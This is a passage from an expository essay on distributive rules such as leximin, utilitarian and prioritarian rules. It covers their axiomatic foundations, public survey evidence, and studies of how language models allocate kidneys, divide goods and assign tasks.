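| Strong Pareto | (3, 9) is better than (3, 8) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
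| Separability | The ranking of (5, x) and (8, x) does not depend on x | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer | (5, 6) is at least as good as (3, 8) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond equity | (3.01, 4) is at least as good as (3, 1000) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Anonymity means that it makes no difference who occupies which position. Under strong Pareto, an allocation is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Maximin violates strong Pareto because it gives no weight to gains above the lowest level. It does satisfy weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains.

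Separability means that people whose welfare is the same under both options have no influence on the choice. Maximin violates it. It prefers (8, 10) to (5, 10) but ranks (8, 3) and (5, 3) equally, so the second person's level affects the ranking even though it is the same under both options. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives leximin and the utilitarian rule as examples that satisfy separability. Buchak's rule violates it. Suppose two people can end up at 2 and 9 or at 4 and 5, while a third is unaffected. With r(p) = p², Buchak's rule selects 4 and 5 if the third person is at 0, but 2 and 9 if the third person is at 100. A hospital using this rule would have to know everyone else's welfare before choosing between two patients.

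The Pigou-Dalton principle concerns transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one that keep the total the same and do not reverse their order. Utilitarians are indifferent to such transfers, so they satisfy the version in the table. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) uses a strict version, which utilitarians do not satisfy because it requires the transfer to be an improvement. Hammond equity drops the condition that the total stays the same. It covers any change that raises the worse-off person and lowers the better-off one without reversing their order. In the table's example, the worse-off person gains a hundredth of a unit and the better-off person loses 996 units.

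### From Hammond equity to leximin

Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) gives a version with a slightly stronger equity axiom. It also states independence, the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two options.

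The three kidney patients illustrate the argument. Patient B has 14 years whether the kidneys go to B and C or to A and B, so only A and C are in conflict. Giving the kidneys to B and C results in 1, 14 and 20 years for A, B and C respectively. By Hammond equity, 2, 14 and 5 years would be at least as good, because A gains and C loses but still has more years than A. Giving the kidneys to A and B results in 3, 14 and 6 years, which is better than 2, 14 and 5 by strong Pareto, and therefore better than giving them to B and C.

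The argument takes more steps when there are several losers. Suppose an allocator could replace (1, 100, 100) with (2, 3, 3). Imagine that the worst-off person first rises from 1 to 1.3 while the second person falls from 100 to 2.9. The worst-off person then rises to 1.6 while the third person falls from 100 to 2.9. Each step affects only two people, so Hammond equity applies to both steps. Everyone is better off at (2, 3, 3) than at (1.6, 2.9, 2.9), so (2, 3, 3) is also better than (1, 100, 100). With a million losers, the same argument splits the worst-off person's gain into a million steps.

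Utilitarians accept anonymity and strong Pareto too, so the disagreement is over Hammond equity. That axiom is as extreme as the rule it leads to, since by itself it implies that taking 14 years from C to give A one more day makes things no worse. d'Aspremont and Gevers attribute their version to "extremist equity considerations" and mention Harsanyi's "cogent examples" against it. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a similar condition for groups, under which a small enough transfer to a worse-off group is always an improvement, however much of it is lost in the transfer.

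People who reject leximin because of such cases therefore have no reason to accept Hammond equity. But its supporters might not have noticed that, as the theorem shows, a view about conflicts between two people commits them to sacrificing any number of people. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) shows that other ideas of equity also extend beyond two-person conflicts. If an allocator treats every such conflict equitably in some sense, and also satisfies independence, all its choices must be equitable in that sense.

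Barrett (2020) argues that no known proof of maximin supports reading the theorem as showing that leximin strikes the right balance between equality (Hammond equity) and efficiency (Pareto). On Barrett's analysis, any reasonable conception of equality has a certain formal property, and adding that property to the existing proofs makes their premises inconsistent.

### What each rule needs to measure

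d'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They suppose that the welfare numbers show only who is better off than whom. Any rescaling that preserves the order then carries the same information, so it should not change the ranking of allocations. An allocator with only this information cannot distinguish a move from (3, 8) to (5, 7) from a move from (3, 1000) to (3.01, 4). In both, the worse-off person rises, the better-off person falls and their order stays the same. The allocator must therefore settle all such conflicts in the same way. Combined with independence, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, this leaves just two rules, leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which always sides with the better-off. Ruling out leximax takes only a minimal concern for equity.

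In this derivation, leximin ignores the size of C's loss because d'Aspremont and Gevers assume that the allocator cannot measure it. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* defends the equity axiom on similar grounds. When a scale has only an order, nobody can tell whether one person gained as much as another lost, so the Pigou-Dalton principle cannot be applied and Hammond equity is the natural substitute.

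If the allocator can compare gains and losses but not levels, adding a different constant to each person's numbers should make no difference. The only rule that meets this condition along with independence, anonymity and strong Pareto is the utilitarian one, which ranks outcomes by the sum of those numbers. The Atkinson formula, which needs a true zero, also has an axiomatic basis. Cousins explains that axioms from the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, together with Pigou-Dalton, lead to sums of powers or logarithms of people's levels.

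The choice among the three patients shows how much depends on the scale:

| Welfare measure | Leximin | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years remaining, w | A and B | B and C | A and B |
| Months remaining, 12w | A and B | B and C | A and B |
| −1/w | A and B | A and B | Needs positive numbers |
| Years since diagnosis, w + 4 | A and B | B and C | B and C |
| Age at death | B and C | B and C | B and C |

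Replacing w with −1/w keeps everyone in the same order, so maximin still ties the two options that give A a kidney, and leximin still picks A and B. But the totals now equal the prioritarian scores at e = 2, so the utilitarian choice switches from B and C to A and B. A utilitarian who thinks −1/w is the correct measure of welfare therefore makes the same choices as a prioritarian who thinks w is and sets e at 2.

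In the next row, all three patients received their diagnosis four years ago and the hospital counts survival from that date. This adds 4 to every number, which reverses the prioritarian choice but leaves the other two unchanged. In the last row, A is 70, B is 50 and C is 30, and the numbers measure how long each person lives in total. The utilitarian choice stays the same because a patient's age adds the same amount under every option. Leximin switches to B and C, since C would die youngest without a kidney. Leximin is therefore very sensitive to whether the designer defines the worst-off patient as the one with the fewest remaining years or the one with the shortest life.

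Leximin requires only a ranking of levels, but this often saves us no measurement. For example, data on remaining years of life already provide levels, gains and a zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the saving "illusory" once comparisons between people are possible at all. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives a reason. If Ann and Bob start at the same level and later reach the same higher level, their gains must be equal. So if we can also measure each person's own gains, comparing levels between people is enough to compare gains too.

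The advantage is more convincing for a hardship score that a case worker assigns from 1 to 10. Such a score may rank applicants well even if nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Adding these scores makes little sense, but leximin uses only their ranking. A scale that measures both gains and levels but has no true zero is an intermediate case. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, for such scales, much the same axioms leave only leximin and rules that rank options by their sums whenever the sums differ.

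### Harsanyi's theorem and fair chances

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 rests on three assumptions and does not use a veil of ignorance. The first is that expected utility measures each person's interests. The second is that the allocator ranks risky policies by the expected value of some score for their outcomes. The third is *ex ante* Pareto: a policy is at least as good as another if it gives everyone at least as much expected utility. The allocator's score must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, as Fleurbaey (2009) explains in *Assessing risky social situations*, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

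The earlier example of Carlie and Dave shows why. Both expect 50 whether the allocator flips a coin to decide who gets 80 and who gets 20 or gives each of them 50 for certain, so by *ex ante* Pareto the two policies are equally good. The value of the coin flip is the average of the scores for (80, 20) and (20, 80), which are equal by anonymity. So (80, 20) has the same score as (50, 50), and the allocator cannot give any weight to inequality. Anyone who gives priority to the worse-off has to reject one of the premises.

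Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had proved only "representation theorems" with little ethical content, because the utilities in them describe people's attitudes to gambles, which may not match their welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by assuming a utilitarian ranking of riskless options that is independent of the theorem. They prove that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum. This strengthens the link to utilitarianism, although the weights may still differ between people.

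In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about expected scores. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his objection with one kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. Many people think it better to toss a coin than to just give the kidney to one of them. An allocator that considers only final outcomes cannot rank the coin toss higher, because either way one patient ends up with a kidney and the other without. This counts against leximin on final years as much as against the utilitarian rule.

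A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with the philosopher John Broome, is that losing a fair lottery is a better outcome than losing without one. If the welfare measure includes that difference, even a utilitarian will choose the lottery. A system that measures only remaining years of life omits the difference, so its designers would have to require the lottery separately.

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider whether an even chance of a kidney could be worth more to a patient than half a kidney's value. If a kidney is worth 10 and an even chance is worth 6, tossing a coin between two patients produces a total value of 12, compared with 10 for giving the kidney directly to one of them. But ordinary caution about risk makes an even chance worth less than half a kidney's value. With Buchak's r(p) = p², each patient's chance is worth 2.5, so the toss produces a total of 5.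 They conclude that theories like Buchak's have great difficulty justifying the lottery, and that a theory in which people can value chances in themselves does better.

An allocator could instead equalise people's expected welfare and stop ranking policies by the expected score of their outcomes. Fleurbaey illustrates the problem with a change in climate that would certainly make the distribution of welfare much worse, although nobody knows whether people in high or low latitudes would suffer. If each person's expected welfare stays the same, this allocator must treat the change as harmless even though the result is certain to be terrible.

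The other option is to reject *ex ante* Pareto, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) recommend in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* They discuss policies that slightly lower everyone's expected welfare but substantially help those who end up worst off. An allocator that cares about inequality would prefer 49 each for Carlie and Dave if it knew the coin would land heads, and also if it knew the coin would land tails. It therefore knows what it would choose with full information, and has good reason to choose that now. This seems to me the most convincing reply to Harsanyi, because it rejects *ex ante* Pareto only where risk creates inequality.

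Ordinary prioritarian scoring also penalises risks that cannot make people unequal. Suppose the coin puts both people at 80 or both at 20. Each expects 50, yet a prioritarian with e = 1 would turn down this gamble for a certain 41 each. Fleurbaey avoids this by first replacing each outcome with the equal level that would be just as good, and then averaging those levels. At e = 1, an outcome with one person at 80 and the other at 20 is as good as 40 each, so a gamble that always ends this way is worth less than the certain 41, while the shared gamble is worth 50 and is preferred. Under maximin, the equal level is the lowest one, so the allocator maximises the expected level of whoever turns out worst off. However, this method largely gives up separability, so decisions about people alive today could depend on how well off past generations were.

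### Many small losses against one large gain

Hammond equity is easy to reject because it is so extreme. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) derives maximin from a much more moderate idea. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is receiving extremely painful shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) compares this with a very expensive drug that greatly helps a few patients with an intractable disease, while everyone else bears a small loss.

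Neither the utilitarian nor the prioritarian rule guarantees protection for the few. Suppose that extending patient A's remaining life from 1 year to 3 would shorten the lives of some number of people with 20 years left by one day each. Utilitarians would refuse if more than 730 people lost a day, and prioritarians at e = 2 would refuse at about 97,000. A higher e raises this limit, but it is always finite.

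Suppose an allocator does promise that 10 extra years for one very badly off person outweigh the loss of a day by each well-off person, however many there are. Fleurbaey and Tungodden combine a promise of this kind with weak Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and replication invariance, which means that copying the whole population does not change the ranking. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Start with one badly off person and 1,000 well-off people, and make 10 million copies of this population.
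2. Give one of the badly off 10 years and take a day from each well-off person. The promise makes this acceptable.
3. Share the 10 years equally among all 10 million badly off people, which is acceptable by Pigou-Dalton.
4. Repeat these two steps 3,650 times. Each badly off person has now gained about 1.3 days, and each well-off person has lost ten years.
5. Return to the original population. By replication invariance, the allocator must accept taking ten years from each of 1,000 people to give one person 1.3 days.

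Because more copies make the gain smaller and more rounds make the losses larger, the moderate promise leads to maximin, at least as long as the badly off stay below one level and the well-off stay above another.

Someone who wants to keep the promise without this consequence could give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe a rule that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst-off. It scores (3, 10) at 16 and (5, 5) at 15, so it ranks the unequal option higher. With two copies of each person, the scores are 66 and 75, and the ranking reverses. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore each choose (3, 10), then choose (5, 5) for the same patients after merging their lists. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance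 too plausible to abandon.

Sakamoto is more willing to give up replication invariance and asks which limits on sacrifice are then consistent with the promise. One limit would let large gains for some fixed number of people, say 1,000, outweigh a small loss to one person. Sakamoto proves that this limit conflicts with the combination of weak Pareto and a minimal form of the promise, even without replication invariance. But a limit based on a fixed share of the population, say 90%, is consistent with the promise. Designers who want both kinds of protection would therefore have to let the answer depend on how many people the system serves.

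### Questions the axioms leave open

The theorems do not determine the value of e or whether welfare should be measured by remaining years or length of life. They also assume that only the distribution of benefits matters. Fleurbaey and colleagues adopt this assumption to simplify their argument, but say they would reject it in general because it ignores things such as consent. It also excludes waiting time and earlier promises to patients, unless the welfare measure includes them.

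The axioms also apply to every conceivable distribution, including populations of any size. Fleurbaey and colleagues defend this by arguing that hypothetical distributions are test cases for a moral theory. Someone building an allocator has a narrower problem and can check which conflicts could arise. A committee that allocates two kidneys at a time will never face a choice in which 97,000 people each stand to lose a day, so the limit on prioritarian protection at e = 2 hardly matters to it. But that number of losers would be quite ordinary for software that sets a national drug budget.

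## What people and language models choose

The axioms leave open how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Many researchers have instead asked members of the public to choose between rules or between patients, and some have since given similar problems to language models. If an operator lets a language model allocate something without stating a rule, the allocation will reflect whatever priorities the model has.

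### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people behind a veil of ignorance would want an AI system to help the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some with many more trees than others. The other three members were bots, though the researchers told participants this in only one study. An AI assistant would add to some of the harvests, and participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest.

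The participant had to tell the assistant either to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start of the round or to collect as many trees as possible. The second option meant working in the fields that were already the best. A control group knew which field they had when they chose, and everyone else chose before finding out.

| Study | Recruits | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) | Odds ratio for repeating a choice against self-interest |
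|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | Not significant |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant | Not significant |

The odds ratios compare people behind the veil with the control group. If half the control group had chosen to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil. The second and third studies were by far the largest, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so these studies give the most reliable estimates. The first study's interval is so wide that it shows little more than the direction of the effect.

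In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of the harvests but no description of either principle, and the veil made no significant difference (p = 0.21). The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore partly explain the effect in the other studies. But the analysis included only 196 people, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as those in the second and third studies.

Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, they randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which instruction the participant would give in another round. The last column of the table covers people who had gained from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off did so again, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen the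 largest harvest, 29% behind the veil and 33% in the control group repeated that choice.

Part of this gap is unsurprising. A control participant who had a poor field and chose to help the worst-off may simply have wanted the help, and would then have no reason to make the same choice with a rich field. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to a principle.

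Harsanyi's argument from the veil treats the choice of a rule as a choice about risk. In the first study, however, participants' attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51%. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and "fair" is the obvious word for an instruction to help the disadvantaged. The 51% may therefore partly reflect how people describe that choice rather than why they made it.

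These studies cannot show that people want maximin, because participants chose between only two principles. The researchers call the first one prioritarian, although they also describe it as raising the lowest harvest in the group, which is maximin. Anyone who gives the worse-off enough extra weight would choose it over the one that produces the largest harvest. Suppose people had to choose between the utilitarian allocation of the kidneys in the earlier example (B and C) and the leximin one (A and B). Everyone with an inequality-aversion parameter above about 1.05 would choose A and B, as would a strict follower of leximin.

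### Veils that favour the greater good

Other experiments with a veil appear to support the utilitarian rule. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that people made more utilitarian choices after reasoning behind a veil. They tested this on a philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a real charitable donation and a policy for self-driving cars. In the philosophical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth into its path. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for themselves. When they then judged the original case, they were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

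Two later experiments used the same method during the first American peak of COVID-19. In their scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In the larger experiment, 61% of participants who first imagined an even chance of being either patient approved of giving the ventilator to the younger one, compared with 53% of those who went straight to the moral question. Without the exercise, older participants were much less willing than younger ones to favour the 25-year-old, but the exercise removed that difference.

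Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. But the findings do not favour the utilitarian rule over leximin, because the two rules agree in these dilemmas:

| Choice | Utilitarian rule | Leximin | The veil moved people towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley kills one or five | Save five | Save five | Saving five |
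| Car kills one passenger or nine pedestrians | Save nine | Save nine | Saving nine |
| Ventilator for patient aged 25 or 65 | Aged 25 | Aged 25 | Aged 25 |
| AI help for rich or poor fields | Rich fields | Poor fields | Poor fields |

In the trolley and car cases, each person either lives or dies, so leximin saves as many people as possible. In the ventilator case, one patient dies under either option, so leximin compares the years the survivor would have left, 55 for the 25-year-old and 15 for the older patient, and chooses the 25-year-old. Plain maximin gives the same answer if it counts age at death, since the shorter life lasts 25 years if the older patient gets the ventilator and 65 if the younger one does. The options that lost support behind the veil were refusing to kill one person to save others, protecting the passenger, and serving whoever came first, none of which gives priority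 to the worst-off.

The stakes may explain some of the remaining difference. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, and it is easier to give up a few pence for fairness than a better chance of survival. Huang and colleagues also asked participants what they would want from a purely self-interested point of view and spelled out the odds, which encourages calculation, whereas Weidinger and colleagues asked their participants to choose a principle.

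The harvesting game also assigned its four fields by random draw, so the odds of ending up in each position do not explain the clash. Those odds did matter within the car study, where participants who imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people were more willing to save the pedestrians than those who imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Equal chances are part of Harsanyi's veil but not Rawls's, so neither set of experiments tests Rawls's claim about choosing when the odds are unknown.

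A survey about newborn babies comes closer to testing maximin, at least when the rule applies to people's chances. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016), Arora, Savulescu and colleagues asked 109 adults, most of them American, which of two critically ill infants should get the only intensive care bed. Respondents could choose the infant with the better prognosis, the one with the worse prognosis, or a coin toss. When treatment gave one infant a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 93% chose the first. In a veil version, respondents imagined that one of the infants was their own child without knowing which, and 89% chose a policy of treating the infant with the better prognosis.

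A coin toss would give the two infants survival chances of 30% and 10%, instead of 60% and zero. Maximin over chances therefore favours the coin, but about nine in ten respondents rejected the coin, with or without the veil. It became popular only when the difference between the infants was tiny. Two thirds of respondents wanted the coin when one infant would live for 40 years and the other for 41. Both leximin and the utilitarian rule, if applied to final outcomes, would decide the case on that single year. An allocator that followed public opinion would treat small differences in a forecast as ties.

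### How much priority the public wants

When people have more than two principles to choose from, many prefer a compromise. In laboratory experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups favoured maximising average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering people a similar "hybrid" principle for AI.

For the three kidney patients, a floor of two or three years rules out giving the kidneys to B and C. The allocator then chooses the remaining option with the higher total, which is giving the kidneys to A and C. This gives up fewer years than leximin does. But if the floor is four years, no option reaches it. A society can usually afford some minimum income for everyone, but an organ allocator may only be able to guarantee a floor so low that it protects nobody.

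Surveys about health policy try to measure how much priority people want to give the worst-off. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, used answers from 244 members of the public. They told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then compared two government programmes. Programme A would add seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three years for the richest and, at first, eight for the poorest. Over seven questions, the researchers lowered the poorest fifth's gain under Programme B until most people switched to A.

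The switching point reveals how a respondent weighs the two groups:

| Type of respondent | Years B must add for the poorest to be as good as A | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the rich | More than 7 | 15.6% |
| Maximises total health | 7 | 2.9% |
| Gives the poor extra weight | Between 3 and 7 | 51.0% |
| Maximin | 3 | 3.5% |
| Puts equality first | Less than 3 | 27.0% |

The median answer corresponds to an inequality-aversion parameter of 10.95 in the Atkinson formula. At that value, the programmes tie when B adds three and a half years for the poorest fifth. The median respondent would therefore give up four healthy years per person in the richest fifth to add half a year per person in the poorest. A utilitarian would require a gain of four years for the same sacrifice, while someone following maximin would accept a gain of one day.

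This seems to put the public well short of maximin, but the survey's steps were too coarse to establish that. People recorded as indifferent at three and a half years probably chose B when it offered the poorest four years and A when it offered three. Someone following leximin would make the same two choices, because at three years the poorest gain equally under both programmes and the richest gain more under A. The median group may therefore include both people who give the poorest moderate priority and people who give them absolute priority.

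The estimate also changes with the method. Robson and colleagues showed respondents an animated video to encourage careful thought, which they suggest may have made extreme answers less common. An earlier English survey used face-to-face interviews and half-year steps, and its answers implied a parameter of 28.9. In two Spanish surveys, the median respondent always chose the programme for the poor, even when the poor would have gained more from the alternative. No value of the parameter can represent those choices, because a gain never counts as a loss in the Atkinson formula.

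However, a policy decision may not require a precise value for the parameter. Robson and colleagues, for example, compare two ways to spend a fixed budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone would produce 4,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health) per 100,000 people. Concentrating the reminders on the most deprived people would produce 3,850, which is just under 4% fewer (the "price of fairness"). The targeted programme scores higher if the parameter exceeds 8, as it does in both English estimates.

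### Public judgements in a kidney algorithm

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built public judgements into an allocator. They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a kidney policy should consider. Age had the most support, with 80 people in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health.

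Another 289 people compared eight fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Respondents chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6% of theirs.

None of the rules compared so far matches all of these preferences. Favouring the young fits maximin if welfare means length of life. Favouring patients without cancer is closer to the greatest-gain rule. Counting past drinking against someone depends on a view about personal responsibility, and a welfare function includes no such view unless the designer adds it to the welfare measure.

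The researchers turned the comparisons into a score p for each type of patient, chosen so that

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular type of patient has a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission has a score of 0.236, so the formula predicts that people would choose the first over the second 81% of the time. People might answer this way even if they all thought saving the first was only slightly more important, so the scores don't show that they think it is four times as important.

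Freedman and colleagues' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among the plans that reach it. They did not let the scores decide whether two patients of one type should come before three of another, because the survey had not included that question.

Although the scores were only a tie-breaker, they had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations covering five years, the algorithm matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs with or without the scores. With them, the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed very little, so the effect came from the ranking.

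Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Other pairs still found a donor at roughly the same high rate. Weighting patients by public opinion therefore lowered the chances of unpopular patients who already had poor chances, the opposite of what maximin over chances would do. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend these weights for a real exchange and would first consult patients, donors, surgeons and other staff.

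### Language models as allocators

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presented the same eight patients to language models. The models' choices matched people's on the two most deserving patients and the two least deserving, but many models weighed the patients' traits more rigidly. People usually preferred the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger was a heavy drinker with cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

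Like leximin, this allows no trade-offs, but the models gave absolute priority to a characteristic rather than to the worst-off person. In other scenarios, the models put more weight than people did on the years a transplant would add and less on how long a patient had waited.

Repeated answers from the same model also varied far less than answers from different people. Across 14 choices between pairs of patients, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for most models. Consistency is desirable because identical patients should not get different decisions by chance. But if the public is closely split, say 55 to 45, a consistent model gives every kidney to one type of patient. A coin toss would avoid this, but when Dickerson and colleagues offered one, people often used it and the models rarely did.

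Further training brought the models' choices closer to people's. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of those people's other decisions before training and 77% after. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, predicted 78%, so an operator who only wants to reproduce public choices has little reason to use a language model. Training also led the models to toss coins, but mostly in cases where people had made a choice.

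*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested maximin more directly by asking models to divide several items fairly. In one example, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The maximin division gives the first item to the first person and the rest to the second, for totals of 45 and 65. The utilitarian division gives totals of 80 and 40. Giving both people the same total, 35 each, requires throwing away the second item.

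One study compared four models from 2024 with people who had answered the same ten problems in an earlier experiment. People often chose perfect equality even when another division would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. In one problem, 33% of people did so, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's answers and none from the other models. The models more often chose divisions that were efficient or free of envy, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. They gave little independent weight to maximin, and tended to choose the division that was best for the worst-off person only when it was also free of envy.

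In another problem, the allocation that made everyone equal also yielded the largest total. The best division of the items gave three people 45, 40 and 45, with five units of money left to hand out. Giving all the money to the second person brought everyone to 45. Of the human respondents, 55% found this answer, while GPT-4o gave it 8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Such failures may come more from weak problem-solving than from a lack of concern for equality. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem they tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did the same, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 hardly ever did. The models' explanations showed that they usually handed out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, a method that seldom finds an equal division. Newer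 models are much better at such calculations, so the gap between the divisions they can construct and those they select from a list has probably narrowed.

A model can also allocate over many rounds. In Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, each of 20 models assigned tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. The number of tasks a recipient received stood for its welfare. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. The final score multiplied the two. This table shows part of the ranking, along with three simple rules that the researchers used for comparison:

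| Allocator | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with fewest tasks so far | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Recipients with best results so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2nd) | 29.04 | 0.531 | 59.38 |
| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Random choice | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
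| GPT-5-High (20th) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

The rule in the first row always serves the recipient with the fewest tasks and breaks ties by past results. It is effectively leximin applied to the number of tasks, and it beat every model. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. However, the ranking depends on the decision to multiply fairness by efficiency, and the Gini coefficient does not measure how the worst-off are doing. Moving a task from the busiest recipient to the second-busiest improves the coefficient without helping a recipient that has no tasks.

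Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency. Poor judgement may explain the results in the table better, because a competent utilitarian would have come much closer to the 122 that the second rule achieved. GPT-5-High was less fair than any other model and less efficient than most. The researchers found that several models relied too heavily on recipients' initial ratings and too little on actual results. Unequal allocations can therefore come from misjudging who would use a resource well, even when nobody has decided to sacrifice equality for a larger total.

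Small changes to the instructions altered the allocations. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence per decision, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, but made the allocations considerably less efficient. Appealing to fairness as a value raised the score by only 0.02. An operator who shortens a model's answers to save money might therefore change who gets the resource. Writing the allocation rule in ordinary code avoids this, and the rule in the first row takes only a few lines.

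### What stated choices can justify

Such evidence can help show whether the public would accept a rule, which matters for a system that people cannot avoid. It can also narrow the range for a parameter once an institution has chosen a type of rule, as in the screening example. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot conclusively settle which principles an AI system should follow. Even if most people behind a veil of ignorance chose to ignore a small minority, that minority would still have grounds to object.

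Using a survey also requires moral judgements that the survey cannot supply, such as which answers should count. In England, for example, 27% of respondents would accept a smaller gain for the poorest to reduce inequality, and 16% gave the rich priority. A median gives each respondent equal influence, but it allows the 27% to pull the result towards leximin even though leximin rejects levelling down. Freedman and colleagues let the public choose which characteristics were acceptable, and most respondents did not accept race, but this safeguard fails if the majority is prejudiced against the people it is judging.

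A more modest approach is to apply stated choices only to the kind of decision that respondents faced. The kidney algorithm does this by using its scores only to break ties, never to reduce the number of transplants. The same approach would rule out applying the English parameter of 10.95 to individual patients. Respondents were comparing large groups, for which the parameter implies that a year for the poorer group counts about seven times as much as a year for the richer group. For the three kidney patients, a value that high is practically the same as leximin, and respondents were not asked to make that judgement.

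## Training models to protect the worst-served group

Machine-learning researchers have applied the maximin idea to the forecasts that allocators rely on, as well as to the decisions based on them. Under minimax group fairness, developers train a model to make the highest error for any group as low as possible.

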